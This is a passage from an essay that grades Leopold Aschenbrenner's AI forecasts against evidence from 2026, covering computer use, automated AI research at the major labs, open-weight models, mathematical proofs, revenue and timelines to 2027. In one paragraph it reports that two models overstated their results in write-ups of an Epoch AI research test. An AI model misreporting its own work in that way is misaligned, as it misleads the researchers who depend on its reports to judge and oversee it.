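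*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also writes far more before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of test-time compute. Equal loss on one sample of code also doesn't prove that the base models were equally good at everything. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that unhobbling mattered as much as Aschenbrenner expected, since the gains from unhobbling here were about twice those from a better base model.

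Aschenbrenner was less accurate about how much reinforcement learning (RL) models would need. He thought "a small amount of RL" might be enough to teach them to plan and correct their errors, but Kaplan attributes the big gains to large-scale RL.

Aschenbrenner also suspected that agents might not need base models much better than GPT-4. The o3 result partly supports him, because o3 could do tasks of an hour and a half even though its loss was almost the same as GPT-4's 0.91. Agents reached one-week horizons only in 2026, when OpenAI's base models were also improving quickly, so longer projects may depend more on pretraining than he thought.

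### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner called computer use "perhaps the most straightforward" of his three changes. He expected models to join video calls, research things online, send messages, read shared documents and use ordinary apps.

SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark, tests part of this by having models play the strategy card game Slay the Spire on a screen. A model must click the right things and play for long stretches without help. Stewart reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

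Models may have trained on a lot of writing about a game that is almost ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. This is higher than the score on the original, but it isn't an improvement because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The result does suggest that the models weren't relying only on what they had seen in training. Scores at the hardest settings depend on both computer use and skill at the game, so a model that operates the screen perfectly can still lose by choosing the wrong cards.

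Customers already buy agents that use computers to do work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) credit coding and agent tasks with lifting Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But a game and a coding tool barely test the social tasks on Aschenbrenner's list, such as taking part in meetings and dealing with colleagues.

### Learning a job

Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not yet read the company's documents, followed its conversations or studied its code. He thought a very long context (the text a model can take in at once) might be enough to supply that background.

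Epoch AI tried something close to this by giving six models about the same information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. None reliably met Epoch's standards. The models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement. This suggests that missing information was not their main problem.

But each model had only one attempt at each task. A new hire improves during the first month by remembering colleagues' corrections. Aschenbrenner listed long-term memory among the things models lacked, and a long context only partly replaces it. At his own rate of 100 tokens a minute, a month of full-time work produces about a million tokens of thought. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in that much when he wrote, but the new hire's thoughts would fill the context before the company added any documents. A model that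 stays in a job for longer needs a way to decide what to keep. Epoch AI's test shows that companies can give a model the starting information, but it leaves open whether models can learn a job over time.

### GPQA

Models mastered GPQA within the one or two generations Aschenbrenner predicted. People with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%. AI had passed that level by August 2025 at the latest, when GPT-5 came out and scored 88.4% without tools, according to Dubach. That was 14 months after the essay and one numbered generation after GPT-4.

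More of this came from unhobbling than a count of model generations suggests. Better training after the base model was finished had already raised GPT-4's score from about 40% to 50% by the time he wrote.

### Diverging labs

Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to diverge as they stopped publishing their methods. One might get stuck at the data wall while another found a way through.

The labs sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, attributes the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and it overtook its rivals. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, after which it caught up. Anthropic's pretraining loss was also still falling, while OpenAI's was almost flat.

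Aschenbrenner was right that labs would make breakthroughs at different times, but so far their rivals have caught up. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google, which had been further behind for months, scored 166 with Gemini 4 Argon.

### Open models

He also wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing", because outsiders would no longer know the leading labs' methods. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed much closer to the best closed models than that implies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

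The gap hasn't clearly widened since the essay either. Raschka also measured how many days behind each major open model was at its release, and found 71 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. These figures leave out private models, so the leading labs' true lead may be longer.

The size of the gap depends on the test. On one general index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when its makers designed it. In their view, hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas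 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. By that standard, open models have become more competitive since 2025.

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may be part of the explanation. Edison finds the accusations of copying credible but still grades the prediction wrong, arguing that a lab has no lasting advantage if others can cheaply copy its model's abilities. Edison also cites Epoch AI's view that some of DeepSeek's design changes were real innovations. A commenter disputed the grade, arguing that open models remain far behind and that investors clearly believe closed labs have an advantage.

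Edison has the better case on the prediction itself, because a three-month gap is close competition, however the developers achieved it. But if copying explains most of their progress, Aschenbrenner may still have been right that secrecy would stop outsiders from matching the labs independently. Edison doesn't estimate how much copying contributes, and would reconsider the verdict if copying proved to account for a large share and labs found a lasting way to block it.

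## AGI by 2027: how close AI is to doing a researcher's job

As of early December 2026, no AI system can fully do the work of an AI researcher, which is the narrower of Aschenbrenner's two definitions of AGI. Agents do much of the engineering at the leading labs, but people still choose most research directions and judge the results.

### What the labs measured

OpenAI tracks how often coding agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. It estimates that in October 2026 they completed without intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete about 87% of both kinds of task by the end of 2027.

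That extrapolation may be too generous, because researchers changed what they delegated during the year and may have become better at picking suitable tasks. Success also varies widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

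These rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. On METR's tasks, the newest models succeed half the time at work that takes a person about a week. On OpenAI's own research, they succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two to four hours, which is 10 to 20 times shorter. Part of the difference is that OpenAI counts only tasks finished without help. Tasks inside a company also tend to have vaguer goals than tasks designed for a test.

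In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline, and expects even that system to work under human supervision.

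Anthropic instead estimates the share of its whole research and development effort that AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports a share of 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The measure weights tasks by how long people would need to do them. Its clear weakness is that it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

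The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the projection with approval. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. OpenAI instead expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

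Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is quick improvement over five months, but a research project depends on a long series of such choices.

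Google DeepMind reported much less change. In October 2026 it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if he meant that AI helps people design, train and debug newer models. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an internal index, while his remark came in an interview about faster product releases.

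### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

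METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks too.

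The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

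1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. Doubling the total therefore requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. (With Aschenbrenner's even split between hardware and algorithms, it would be exactly three.)
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.
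3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. The company's own measure of AI-led work fits less well. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work entirely and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten times, people would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast, which seems unlikely unless agents also do a great deal of useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The gain in labour may well be large, but the tenfold figure depends on a simple model and on METR's central estimate being right.

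Even a tenfold speed-up would not meet Aschenbrenner's definition if people still had to do the most important parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

### Open-ended research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method. It asked two models to match a recent human method they had not seen and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. Tests of this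 kind quickly become less useful because a published method soon ends up in the next models' training data.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the questions rejected both results.

One method and two questions are a very small sample, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than the ones that failed. Still, OpenAI's researchers describe the same weakness in their daily work. The Rundown AI reports that they criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore be starting to contribute ideas as well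 as code.

Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI covers the work of "an AI researcher or engineer", and the evidence that AI can do this work is much stronger for engineers than for researchers. An agent that can build and run an experiment but can't tell whether it was worth running does most of an engineer's job but only part of a researcher's.

### The mathematical proofs

Aschenbrenner expected models to solve very hard science problems, and in mathematics they did so more than a year before his deadline. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

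AI can do this and still fail to reinvent one training method in large part because attempts at some tasks are much easier to check than attempts at others. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try. After 500 independent tries, the chance of at least one correct proof is above 99%, and a proof checker such as Lean can find it without a person reading all 500. Labs can also use the checker's result as a reward in training.

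A new training method can also be checked, but each check requires training a model, which takes time and money. A method that works in a small run may still fail in a large one. An AI researcher also has to decide which of many possible improvements is worth pursuing, whereas the person who stated a conjecture has already chosen the problem.

Checking AI results still takes work, even in mathematics. OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Such errors would take longer to find in fields with no agreed standard of proof.

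AI research is harder to measure than mathematics but easier than many other kinds of work, because researchers can score many improvements by loss or benchmark results. That is a reason to expect agents to automate it sooner than most other research, but it also means that success there would not guarantee success in other jobs.

### Other remote jobs

Epoch AI tests AI models on tasks from its own work, and the results are a direct reason to think AI has not met Aschenbrenner's wider definition, which covers basically every remote job. The October version of the test had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

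Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do a job. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and chose their own output over better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

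Epoch AI is a small research organisation, so its results can't show how many other jobs AI could do. But research and analysis jobs like Epoch's are a substantial part of remote work.

Software companies have had coding agents for longer than most employers. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software companies, which found that agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the companies shipped. People still have to review the code, so writing it faster can just lengthen the review queue. A drop-in remote worker would have to take over the reviewing as well.

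### Economic value

Aschenbrenner also expected the economic value of AI to grow tenfold every year or two. Revenue, the nearest available measure, has grown at that rate. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). For the industry as a whole, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* combines the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini.

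| Revenue | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies, 2024 | 3.2 times | 24 months |
| Frontier companies, 2025 | 4.7 times | 18 months |
| Frontier companies, early 2026 (annualised) | 8 times | 13 months |
| Anthropic, year to third quarter of 2026 | 12 times | 11 months |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 (annualised) | 4.7 times | 18 months |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but its revenue was still on course to grow tenfold in a year and a half, so the forecast is on track for revenue. AI's value to customers is harder to judge. Todd argues that competition from open models probably holds prices below that value, but the study of software companies suggests that some customers are paying for code that has not yet led to more finished products.

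Aschenbrenner thought the economic value of AI might also jump. A company has to redesign its procedures, connect its data and train its staff before it can use an ordinary chatbot for serious work. If that takes two years and much better models arrive every few months, most companies will never get the full benefit of the models they have. A drop-in remote worker would remove most of this effort. Companies could then automate many jobs at once, including some that older models could have done with enough preparation.

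Anthropic's 144% growth in one quarter looks like the start of such a jump, but the next quarter's slowdown counts against that reading. Much of its revenue comes from coding, where agents need little integration because programmers already work in text and have automatic tests. The jump Aschenbrenner described would have to show up in many other occupations.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the highest chance any of them gave of it arriving before 2029 was 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's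 wider definition.

The main evidence for these short timelines is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, Anthropic. Cotra and Mowshowitz rely on METR's findings there, and Todd's projection uses Anthropic's own figures, so the timelines are far from independent. If the speed-up turned out to be closer to 1.3 times than 2, which METR says would not surprise it, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

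The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published as Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance at about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about whether faster research at the labs will soon lead to AI that can do everything else.

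Aschenbrenner's latest forecast, in his 24 November letter to investors, is that AI could make about three years of progress in 2027. At his original rates, a normal year adds 1 OOM of effective compute, half from hardware and half from algorithms, so three years of progress would be 3 OOMs. If hardware kept adding half an OOM, algorithms would have to supply the other 2.5, five times their usual rate. By the same arithmetic, METR's estimate that overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as usual implies that algorithms are now improving about 2.8 times as fast as usual. His forecast therefore requires AI-assisted research to speed up much more, unless he also counts gains from unhobbling.

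Aschenbrenner's hedge fund gives him a financial interest in the forecast, and nobody can check it until the year is over.

The fund's results are also a poor test of the OOM count. It lost most of its value in July 2026, although training runs did not shrink and algorithms did not become less efficient that month. Returns depend on what a fund paid, when it bought and what other investors already expected. A fund can profit from chip companies because labs spend heavily, even if AGI is decades away, or lose money on a correct forecast that the market had already priced in.
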